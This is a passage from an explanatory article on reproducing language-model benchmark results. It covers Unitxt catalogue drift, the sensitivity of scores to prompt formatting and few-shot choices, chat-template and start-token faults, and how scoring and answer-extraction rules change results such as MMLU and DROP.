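By September 2024 the catalogue had more than 400 datasets, 200 prompt templates and 80 metrics, and Bandel and colleagues put the number of possible recipes at over 100,000. If STS-B worked with five templates, four formats, three system prompts and four different numbers of few-shot examples, it could be run in 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 configurations, and a paper could describe any of them as "STS-B, run with Unitxt".

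Starting from one configuration and changing one part at a time would take only 13 runs, but it would miss effects that appear only in combination, such as a system prompt that helps with one format and hurts with another. Research on prompt variation, including the DOVE dataset, therefore also covers combinations.

Task files make it easier to compare a new model with published scores because most people don't edit them, so those who use the same release get the same template. Unitxt users can get the same consistency by publishing the full recipe, but many recipes specify only a few settings. An example on Unitxt's package page specifies only the card for the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro and leaves the template, format and system prompt to defaults.

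The designs of lm-eval-harness and Unitxt have become more alike. Version 0.5 of lm-eval-harness lets users replace a task's template and scoring from the command line, while Unitxt's catalogue now includes whole benchmarks, such as `benchmarks.tool_calling`, that users can run by name. Separate parts are better for studying configurations, but a named bundle makes it easier for people to run the same configuration.

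### What a catalogue name identifies

A name such as `cards.stsb` identifies a fixed file only within one version of Unitxt. According to Unitxt's *Releases*, the maintainers moved the STS-B card to a new regression task in version 1.6.0 but kept its name. In version 1.7.0 they moved system prompts to a part of the catalogue called `system_prompts`, so `prompts.helpful` in the paper's recipe no longer matches the naming scheme.

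Renaming an entry tends to cause an error, but editing it under the same name can change scores without one. In version 1.3.0 the maintainers removed a start-of-text marker from the format for Meta's Llama models, and they warn in Unitxt's release notes that this may change the models' results. In version 1.4.0 they changed the scale of BLEU, a translation metric, from 0–100 to 0–1. A missing marker is harder to spot than this change, which turned a score of 30 into 0.30.

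Edits can also affect recipes that do not specify every setting. Version 1.9.0 changed the default format, which affected every run that did not specify one. Version 1.12.0 changed the random choice of few-shot examples. According to Unitxt's release notes, this should not change overall scores beyond random fluctuation. Version 1.17.1, according to Unitxt, corrected the WikiTQ test in a table benchmark to use one few-shot example, again without renaming the benchmark.

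The release notes do not always reveal such changes in time. The notes for version 1.10.2 describe it as fully compatible with the previous release, although it included a correction to MRR, a metric for search results. The notes for version 1.10.3 list the same correction as incompatible and warn that it may change scores.

Unitxt has some safeguards. It does not save an entry under an existing name unless the user sets `overwrite=True`. Since version 1.15.9, maintainers can mark an entry as deprecated or turn it into a link to another entry. Version 1.7.1 added utilities for comparing a dataset's examples between Unitxt versions, which is a sensible check before an upgrade.

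Evaluations can differ even when the Unitxt version number is the same. A user can overwrite an entry in the library's own folder without changing the version number. Two organisations can also use the same name for different entries in their private catalogues. The data may change too, as with lm-eval-harness. The documentation's example card, for instance, doesn't specify a dataset revision. Unitxt's maintainers removed the card for FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, after the dataset disappeared from Hugging Face.

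Users can also change a catalogue entry as they load it. The release notes for version 1.7.0 show a card for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, that uses the standard classification task with a different metric. Readers can't tell from the name `cards.cola` that the metric is different, so they have to open the card to check.

Even the documentation contains an example of configuration drift. *Datasets* loads a translation test with three few-shot examples, then gives a shorter command described as giving the same results, but that command requests five examples. Both versions also select "the first template" on the card, so reordering the card's templates would change the prompt.

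To let others rebuild an evaluation, a user should record the harness version and the dataset revision, as for an ordinary task file, and also:

- the versions of Unitxt and the `datasets` library
- the full recipe, with the defaults written out
- the few-shot examples
- the contents of any private or edited entries

Publishing the prompts as well is safer, because later edits to the catalogue cannot change the published copy. Unitxt produces an ordinary Hugging Face dataset with a finished prompt in each row, which users can save or upload. The `formats.chat_api` format is an exception. It produces a list of messages and the model's software adds the markers, so users of that format also need to record the model's chat template.

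### Unitxt in 2026

IBM still maintains Unitxt, but new releases have become smaller. The latest version, 1.26.10, came out on 27 May 2026. The copy on the Hugging Face Hub was already at 1.26.3 in July 2025, so releases since then have changed only the last part of the version number, which projects normally reserve for fixes.

In 2024 Bandel and colleagues criticised lm-eval-harness, HELM and similar frameworks for tying data preparation too closely to the software that runs the models. Unitxt prepares data and computes scores, but it now also has its own command for running models, which makes it an evaluation harness as well as a catalogue. The command has options such as `--limit`, `--log_samples` and `--apply_chat_template` that users of lm-eval-harness will recognise. Unitxt also covers images, speech and code.

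Much of the evidence of adoption comes from IBM. The 2024 paper reports that several IBM teams used Unitxt for training and evaluation, and IBM's *Unitxt* shows how to evaluate IBM's Granite models with it. Red Hat, which IBM owns, links the library to its own planned AI evaluation software in its 2026 *unitxt package update request*.

The connections to HELM and lm-eval-harness are better evidence of interest outside IBM, although they don't show how many people use them. Outside developers also help maintain the catalogue. Yifan Mai, the HELM article's first author, contributed the correction to the WikiTQ test.

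## How prompt wording, formatting and examples change scores

Unitxt splits a prompt into separate parts, so a researcher can change one and run the benchmark again. Researchers have done this with nearly every part. In pre-2025 models, changing a colon or a space could move a score by tens of points. Wording and layout matter much less for the strongest recent reasoning models, but small models and runs without reasoning can still be sensitive to them.

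### What each choice changes in the model's input

A model receives its prompt as a list of token numbers, so any edit to the text gives it a different input. Many tokenizers combine a word with the space before it, which makes " A" and "A" two different tokens. The table uses the earlier quiz question about the capital of France.

| Choice | Example of a change | Effect on the tokens |
|---|---|---|
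| Instruction wording | Adding "Answer the following question" | Adds tokens and moves all later ones to new positions |
| Separators, spaces and capitals | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER :" | Replaces the tokens of the label, with the same meaning |
| Option labels | "C. Paris" becomes "III. Paris" | Changes the prompt and also the answer the model has to give |
| Option order | Paris moves from C to A | Reorders the options and changes the correct letter |
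| Few-shot examples | Five examples instead of two, or the same two reversed | Adds or reorders whole blocks, including the answers the model may imitate |
| System message | Adding "You are a helpful assistant" | Adds text before the question, usually inside its own markers |
| Chat template | On instead of off | Adds the markers that chat models saw in training |

One setting can change several aspects of a prompt at once. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, turning on the chat template also removes the space that the harness normally puts between "Answer:" and the answer.

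### Formatting alone: Sclar and colleagues

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the layout of prompts without changing their meaning. They wrote a small grammar of formats in which each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Formats can differ in the separator, the use of capitals, the symbol between fields or the numbering style.

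"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten randomly chosen prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the few-shot examples and their order fixed. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points across tasks, models and numbers of examples. The largest gap, 76 points, occurred with Llama-2-13B.

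Some of the typical gap is noise. If ten equally good formats each scored about 50% on 1,000 items with independent errors, the best and worst would still differ by about 5 points on average. The formats shared the same items, so the real noise was probably smaller. It can't explain the largest gaps, some of which came from a single edit:

| Task number | Lower-scoring format | Higher-scoring format | Accuracy |
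|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | `passage:{}` `answer:{}` | `passage {}` `answer {}` | 4.3% → 82.6% |
| 317 | `Passage::{}` `Answer::{}` | `Passage:: {}` `Answer:: {}` | 7.6% → 63.8% |
| 904 | `input:: {}` `output:: {}` | `input::{}` `output::{}` | 41.8% → 61.6% |
| 322 | `COMMENT: {}` `ANSWER: {}` | `comment: {}` `answer: {}` | 61.4% → 71.4% |

Adding a space after the double colon raised the score on task 317 and lowered it on task 904. Task 280 has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of 4.3% means that the format led the model to wrong answers.

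Sclar and colleagues chose these examples because their effects were large. Across all 53 tasks, 11% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points under likelihood scoring, and 24% did so when the researchers checked the start of the generated text instead. They also tested chains of two edits. Accuracy rose with both edits or fell with both in about a third of chains, the share expected from random ordering, so improving a format step by step is not a reliable way to find the best one.

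Testing many formats in full takes a lot of compute, so Sclar and colleagues built a search tool, FormatSpread. It keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step it draws a plausible accuracy for every format, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more items, and updates the estimate. It uses half of its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst.

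The tool used 40,000 evaluations instead of the 320,000 needed to test all 320 formats fully. It measured a median gap of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for a compressed Llama-2-70B, with maximum gaps of 56 and 88 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 7.5, because testing more formats can widen the gap between best and worst but never narrow it.

Larger models, instruction tuning and extra few-shot examples did not remove the effect. Formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for whole templates, with the same template performing best across models on only about 30% of datasets. Training on several templates per dataset narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates, but each added template helped less than the one before.

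Individual answers can also change while the average score stays the same. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 predictions, or about 5%.

### The number, order and separation of few-shot examples

Five few-shot examples can be arranged in 120 different orders, and most papers report results for only one. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work on the effect of example order in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the examples could change accuracy substantially, and that a good order for one model often failed with another. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) found that order mattered much less when the prompt contained hundreds of examples.

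Su and colleagues varied only the character between examples in the prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols on MMLU. The best and worst scores differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On a common-sense test, the larger Llama model was more sensitive, with a gap of 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for the 8B version.

GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its mean over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark was an extreme case. Few evaluators would use a question mark, but people do use some of the other characters that lowered scores, such as "#" and "&". A line break, the usual choice, was among the best. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

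### Many choices at once: DOVE

These experiments mostly varied one kind of choice at a time. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) used Unitxt to vary five at once: 13 instruction wordings, 6 kinds of option label, 7 separators between options, 6 option orders, and zero or five examples. This produced 6,552 prompts per question. They applied these variations to 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, ran small open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, and published more than 250 million outputs.

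OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, ranged from 1% to 99% across thousands of prompts, each tested on only 100 questions, so the extremes are far from typical. The range may also mostly reflect a preference for certain answer positions, because one of the six option orders always puts the correct answer first. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with one that always put the correct answer last.

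To isolate the effect of wording, Habba and colleagues averaged each wording's accuracy over all the other choices. Mistral's average accuracy differed by 8 points between the best and worst wordings. The best labels also varied by model. OLMoE, the OLMo version in this comparison, did best with Greek letters, which came third for Mistral.

Scores were more stable with five examples in the prompt than with none, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points on the datasets that Habba and colleagues plotted. The examples made little difference on some tests, including the legal questions in MMLU-Pro.

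The dataset also helps with choosing a prompt on a limited budget. Choosing each element of the prompt, such as the label or the separator, by its own average score worked better than copying the best complete prompt seen so far. The best complete prompt became a reliable choice only after tens of millions of observations, probably because a high score on a small sample is often luck.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

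A prompt can lower a score without making the model's answers worse. If a new wording leads the model to write "the third option" instead of "C", a scorer that accepts only "C" marks a correct answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. On ARC, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

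A rule-based scorer can also make results more stable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used one that recognises equivalent formulas, and the results were about as stable as with a model judge.

Individual answers still changed between templates. Human annotators read Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 templates, and the model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. The averages were stable partly because gains and losses cancelled out.

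Much of the older evidence relied on likelihood scoring or simple text matching, so it probably overstates how much the models' knowledge depended on the prompt. But published scores came from the same kinds of scorer, so the evidence doesn't overstate the problem for people comparing them.

### Reasoning models

The four public GPQA-Diamond setups that Epoch AI compared also differ in the wording and layout of the prompt:

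| Library | Text before the question | Labels | Instruction about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval-harness | "What is the correct answer to this question:" | (A) | Ends with "Let's think step by step:" |
| OpenAI simple-evals | Request to answer a multiple-choice question | A) | Before the question: think step by step, and end with "Answer:" and the letter |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | None | (A) | After the options: give the final answer as a letter |
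| Groq openbench | Same request as simple-evals | A) | Before the question: end with "Answer:" and the letter |

OpenAI's simple-evals also uses different system messages for different models. GPT-4.1 gets "You are a helpful assistant", Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets a long message, and reasoning models get none. Two scores from the same library may therefore come from different prompts.

The average scores of gpt-oss across such settings, 74% to 80%, did not differ significantly. Epoch AI saw scores vary about as much between runs of a single setup. It concludes that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks, but can still matter a lot when a model works as an agent.

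A larger test supports the first part of that conclusion. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three prompts: a plain request, a system message describing an expert and a method, and a system message to answer with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, the data were precise enough to rule out differences of more than 2 points.

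When scores are this close to 100%, a prompt can lower them much more than it can raise them. Turning off reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5 points, far more than any change of prompt did.

Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored between 57% and 63%. Their averages barely changed either, but the data could not rule out a difference of 2 points. When Ku shuffled the answer options, these models switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, compared with 0.5% to 6.2% for the other six. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts. That difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set.

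*CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, compares original questions with rewritten versions that have the same logic. Average accuracy hardly changed for any model. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved both versions of a problem clearly less often than their average accuracy, while for GPT-5.5 the gap was only 0.76%. Part of the gap may be chance, since a model that samples its answers can also fail on a second run of the same prompt.

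The strongest evidence that models are still sensitive to prompt changes comes from *Brittlebench*, a Meta paper by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026). They built a tool on lm-eval-harness that alters benchmark questions without changing the correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks run without few-shot examples.

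| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score by a similar amount. That matters for users, who make typos, but less for reproducing a benchmark, since two teams rarely differ in how many typos they add. The changes in the second and fourth columns are closer to ordinary configuration drift. Extra characters such as line breaks and quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. Paraphrases had almost no effect except on GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

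Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. If p is the share of prompt versions under which a model answers a given question correctly, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first part of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second comes from answers that change with the prompt. In an invented test with two questions, a model answers one correctly under every version of the prompt and the other under half of them. The first part is 0.0625 and the second is 0.125, so the prompt accounts for two thirds of the variance. In the experiment, the prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only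 once, so they include random variation between runs.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly more robust. The average drop from the most harmful word-level changes shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Ku's results suggest that models with built-in reasoning are less affected by changes of instruction, but Ku did not add typos, so the two experiments don't conflict.

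Prompts can affect scores more on harder tasks. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions and got average accuracies from 36% to 54%. Each average came from three runs and had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so 17 equally good prompts would typically span about 11 points by chance. The observed span of 18 points suggests that the choice of prompt has a real effect, but one smaller than 18 points.

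Requiring a set output format can also create a gap between models that otherwise score about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on difficult mathematics problems when they could reason freely. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that their scores diverged sharply when they had to follow a set format.

### Missing and doubled markers

If an evaluator leaves out the chat template, the model still runs. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that even a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so it cannot reject a badly formatted one. It may continue the question, imitate a web page or answer in an unexpected form, which lowers its score. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) warns of "severe, silent performance degradation" when the format differs from the one used in training.

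Chat templates can contain more than turn markers. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning section at the start of the assistant's turn, which makes Qwen3 answer without reasoning first. An evaluator who overlooks that setting would test the model in a different mode than intended.

Many models also expect a special start token at the beginning of the prompt. It can appear twice because the chat template writes it into the text, and the tokenizer then treats the result as ordinary text and adds another. Raschka, in *why prompt templates matter*, notes that this happens silently, and that Hugging Face recommends applying the template and tokenizing in one step. The extra token moves everything after it by one position, which can be enough to make Llama 3 models produce a completely different text even under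 greedy decoding.

The inference engine llama.cpp has had both faults, a missing start token and a duplicated one. In 2023 its perplexity measurements lacked the start token. ggerganov (2023), in *llama : require first token to be BOS*, added it to each chunk of text and then updated the project's published perplexity values. A later fix, llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*, dealt with the duplication. The software had a step for removing duplicate tokens but could skip it when the user's settings and the template disagreed, which left two start tokens in the prompt.

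A single space can make two tools tokenize the same conversation differently. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares a Llama 2 conversation in Hugging Face's software and in Axolotl, a training tool. Axolotl's version has a space after the start token, so the token IDs differ even though the conversation looks the same to a reader.

The cause of a low score is hard to trace. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the page for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, users tried to explain why they got 76.95 on GSM8K when Meta reported 84.5. The gap is far too large to be sampling error on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. One reply told them to compare two task files, and another user questioned which model the higher score belonged to.

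The logged prompt will usually reveal a missing chat template, but it may not reveal a doubled start token, because the tokenizer can add the second one after the harness has saved the text. To find it, an evaluator has to print the token IDs that the model received and count the start tokens.

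## How answers are scored

A harness applies a scoring rule to the model's output, and the choice of rule can affect the score more than the prompt does. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once. Applying three different extraction rules to the same saved text gave accuracies of 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%. Likelihood scoring avoids extraction, but evaluators still have to choose which text to score and how to correct for its length.

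### Turning probabilities into a choice

An answer option may be several tokens long, and a model gives probabilities for only one token at a time. The harness therefore adds up the logarithms. For a prompt x and an option a with tokens a₁ to aₘ, the score is:

S = log P(a | x) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The harness picks the option with the highest S. The log of a probability is never positive, so an extra token can never raise the sum, which favours short options. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* and the appendix by Biderman and colleagues describe three corrections. In the table, U is the option's log-probability after neutral text such as "Answer:", without the question.

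| Score | Formula | Name in lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | S | `acc` |
| Per token | S / number of tokens | Not reported |
| Per byte | S / number of bytes | `acc_norm` |
| Corrected for the option's own probability | S − U | `acc_mutual_info` |

Suppose the question is "What causes the tides?" and a model has to choose between "the wind" (two tokens) and "mainly the gravity of the Moon" (six tokens). With these invented log-probabilities, the sum favours the wrong answer and the three corrections favour the right one:

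| Score | "the wind" | "mainly the gravity of the Moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | **−3.0** | −4.8 |
| Per token | −1.5 | **−0.8** |
| Per byte (8 and 30 bytes) | −0.375 | **−0.16** |
| Corrected, with U = −5.0 and −12.0 | 2.0 | **7.2** |

The last correction measures how much the question raises an option's probability. "The wind" is a common phrase, and the question makes it only about seven times more likely (e² ≈ 7.4), but makes the answer about the Moon more than a thousand times more likely. This correction requires an extra run of the model for each option, because the harness has to measure U separately.

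Dividing by length can also mislead. The end of a long option is often easy to predict from its beginning, which improves the average whether or not the option is true. The per-token version also depends on the tokenizer. If another model gave each option the same total probability as before but split "wind" into three pieces, "the wind" would have four tokens and a score of −0.75, which would make it the chosen answer. EleutherAI leaves per-token scores out of the harness for this reason.

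No formula is best for every benchmark. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the sum and three corrections on 15 models for *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models. For all 15, dividing by the number of characters worked best on HellaSwag, and subtracting U worked best on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, subtracting U was best for ten models and dividing by characters for five. OLMES fixes one formula per benchmark, which lowers scores by about one point or less compared with picking the best formula for each model.

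Single-letter options are normally one token each, so dividing by length changes nothing. However, the model may not be able to answer by letter at all.

### Three implementations of MMLU

In 2023 Hugging Face ran eight models on MMLU with the original code, Stanford's HELM and the January 2023 version of lm-eval-harness. All three used five solved examples and ended the prompt with "Answer:", but they differed in the rest of the prompt and in what they scored:

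| Implementation | Line naming the subject | Label before the question | Label before the options | What it scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | None | None | The probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D |
| HELM | Yes, with an extra space | "Question:" | None | The letter the model wrote |
| lm-eval-harness | No | "Question:" | "Choices:" | The probability of each full answer |

The original code ignores every token except the four answer letters. In Hugging Face's illustration, a model's most probable next token is "Zygote", but the correct letter is more probable than the other three. The original code gives the model a point, but HELM does not because the model would have written "Zygote".

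These were the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original: letter probabilities | HELM: written letter | lm-eval-harness: full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
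| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The two letter-based methods never differ by more than 2.4 points, so cases like "Zygote" must have been rare or had little net effect once the models had seen five examples. Scoring full answers changed the results much more, halving the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 19 and putting Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B.

To do well when scored on answer letters, a model has to identify the right option and match it to its label. GPT-NeoX-20B, which also failed with letters on ARC, scored only about 26% this way. It scored 33.3% under full-answer scoring, which takes the wording of each option into account, so the model could use learned associations between questions and answers.

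LLaMA-65B could already answer with letters, so it had little to gain from this change. The harness now scored each option by a total over its tokens instead of by a single letter, and that total also depends on the option's length and how common its wording is. A correct but long or oddly phrased answer could lose to a short, familiar one, as in the tides example. This probably explains LLaMA-65B's fall, although Hugging Face also changed the prompt and did not test the two changes separately.

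Descriptions of the old harness also differ on whether it scored the answer's letter. Hugging Face says it scored the letter followed by the text, as in "C. The second pharyngeal arch", while Biderman and colleagues say versions before 0.4.0 scored the text without the letter. EleutherAI has since changed the task to match the original, so anyone trying to recreate the 48.8 would need to check the old code.

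### Letters or answer text

On MMLU, Biderman and colleagues isolated the effect of scoring by keeping the lettered prompt and changing only whether the harness compared the letters or the option texts. On ARC-Challenge, they compared the lettered format with the cloze format, which doesn't show the options. None of these runs used few-shot examples.

| Model | ARC, cloze | ARC, letters | MMLU, option text | MMLU, letters |
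|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

The 95% confidence intervals are less than 3 points either way on ARC and less than 1 point on MMLU. The MMLU results support the explanation above. With an unchanged prompt, comparing option texts instead of letters lowered Mistral-7B's score by 10 points and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by 3.

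The answer format can greatly change both a model's ARC score and the gap between models. Falcon-7B is 3 points behind Llama-2-7B with cloze and 17 points behind with letters. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with cloze and 26.5% with letters.

Published ARC scores mix the cloze and letter formats. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B look about equal on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze format and scored them 59.4 and 60.2. Meta had the models answer with letters and reported 67.6 and 78.6. Both sources used 25 examples in the prompt, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

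OLMES allows both cloze and letter formats, because small base models often can't answer by letter and cloze understates the ability of larger ones. Its ARC-Challenge score for Llama-2-7B, 54.2, comes from cloze, and its score for Llama-2-13B, 67.3, comes from letters. Allowing cloze keeps weak models from scoring near chance, but part of the 13-point difference between these two models may come from the change of format. Cloze also doesn't work for options such as "none of the above", which make sense only next to the other options.

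### Averages over questions and over subjects

Once every item has a score, the evaluator still has to choose an average. The earlier invented example, with two subjects of different sizes, gave 63% when averaged over questions and 75% when averaged over subjects. In general, if subject k has nₖ questions and accuracy aₖ:

average over questions = average over subjects + cov(nₖ, aₖ) / mean(nₖ)

Here cov is the covariance between a subject's size and the model's accuracy on it. The two averages agree if size and accuracy are uncorrelated. If a model does worse on the larger subjects, as in the example, the average over questions is lower than the average over subjects. The gap therefore differs between models, and no fixed adjustment can convert one average into the other.

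Some leaderboards also leave out most MMLU subjects. Mai and Liang report in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the HELM Lite leaderboard uses only five of the 57, including abstract algebra and US foreign policy. HELM's separate MMLU leaderboard uses all 57, and the two leaderboards often show different scores for the same model.

### Extracting an answer from generated text

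Under generative scoring, the harness has to recognise a correct answer however the model words it. The best tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test, a difficulty Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluation. Evaluators can restrict the answers so that a simple program can check them, use another model to judge them, or pay people to do it.

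Extracting the answer with a rule requires the least compute. The three rules in the GSM8K experiment took the last number in the text (90.4%), the number after a "####" marker (87.9%), or a number in a loose phrase or after an equals sign (54.6%). Suppose a model writes "The total is 48, which is 12 more than last year." The last-number rule returns 12 and marks a correct 48 wrong. The marker rule returns nothing. A rule that looks for equals signs can pick up an intermediate step instead of the answer. The last-number rule scored highest on this model's outputs, but it would do badly with a model that often adds closing remarks that contain numbers.

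Extracting a model's answer is also difficult on multiple-choice tests. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models, and the scores depended on the rule. One rule accepted only exact wording such as "answer is X", and another looked for a bracketed letter near the end. A third had the model put its choice in a named field, as Qwen3's developers recommend. In one example, different rules extracted different answers from the same Qwen3-32B output.

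A scoring rule may mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to extract the answer from the output, or because the extracted answer doesn't match the form of the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured both kinds of error across 36 models. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B broke the required format in more than 60% of its outputs and Qwen-3 32B in about 20%. On multiple-choice questions, medium and large models often had almost no format errors. When Gemma-3 models had to find an answer in a passage, they kept to the format but lost points because their answers were too wordy to match the reference.

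Such errors can change rankings because they lower some scores more than others. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares scoring by pattern matching, by a language model and by people. On MMLU, Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B under pattern matching but lower under the other two methods. The report attributes this to differences in formatting, such as bold, italic or boxed answers.

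Changing the prompt for one model can fix the format of its answers but makes the comparison less uniform. When Mai and Liang ran MMLU through HELM, Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so they instructed only that model to answer with a single letter. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Sixteen of the 17 open models scored within 2 points of the reported figure. Developers of closed models had often withheld their prompts, so outsiders could not tell which part of the setup caused the gap.

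Saved outputs make it possible to separate what the model wrote from how the harness read it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) uses a design with four scores per model to audit cybersecurity benchmarks:

| Answers generated with | Scored with |
|---|---|
| Original prompt and settings | Original rule |
| Original prompt and settings | Fixed text pattern |
| Standardised prompt and settings | Fixed text pattern |
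| Standardised prompt and settings | Model judge |

Neighbouring rows differ in only one respect, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of that change. Comparing the two middle rows, for instance, shows the effect of generating new answers.

### Why good models failed DROP

The answers in DROP, the reading test mentioned earlier, include numbers, dates and names. When Hugging Face added it to the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's report on the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, describes two faults in the scoring.

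DROP's main metric, F1, compares the words in the model's answer with those in the reference. Precision P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one case the reference answer was 10. The model wrote 10, left a blank line and then invented another passage about a census, imitating the layout of the few-shot examples. Before comparing the two answers, the harness converted numbers to a standard form, so the reference became "10.0". But it did not treat a line break as the end of a word, so it did not parse the model's 10 as a number and left it as "10". The two did not match, so the correct answer scored 0.

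Fixing the number format alone would not have been enough. Only one of the seven distinct words in the model's cleaned-up text would have matched, giving a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.25.

The extra text came from the second fault, which was that the harness stopped generation at the first full stop instead of at a line break. Better models copied the layout of the examples and gave the answer without a full stop, so they kept writing until the invented passage contained one. The same rule cut 12.25 off at "12", and no model in the detailed analysis got any decimal answer right.

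Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break and scored them again. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' other results, but rescoring could not restore digits missing from decimal answers. Hugging Face estimated that a proper correction would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. The errors occurred even though the harness followed DROP's official code very closely. They were noticed because strong models were failing a test that they should have passed.

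### Checking whether two formulas are equal

Matching text is a poor way to mark mathematics, because 14 + 7√2 and 7√2 + 14 are the same number. An equivalence checker converts the model's answer and the reference answer into symbolic expressions and tests whether they are equal. It can fail while extracting, converting or comparing answers.

The Open LLM Leaderboard had all three problems. Its test MATH-Hard consists of the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH. Models had to write "Final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) compares the old checker with a new one, Math-Verify:

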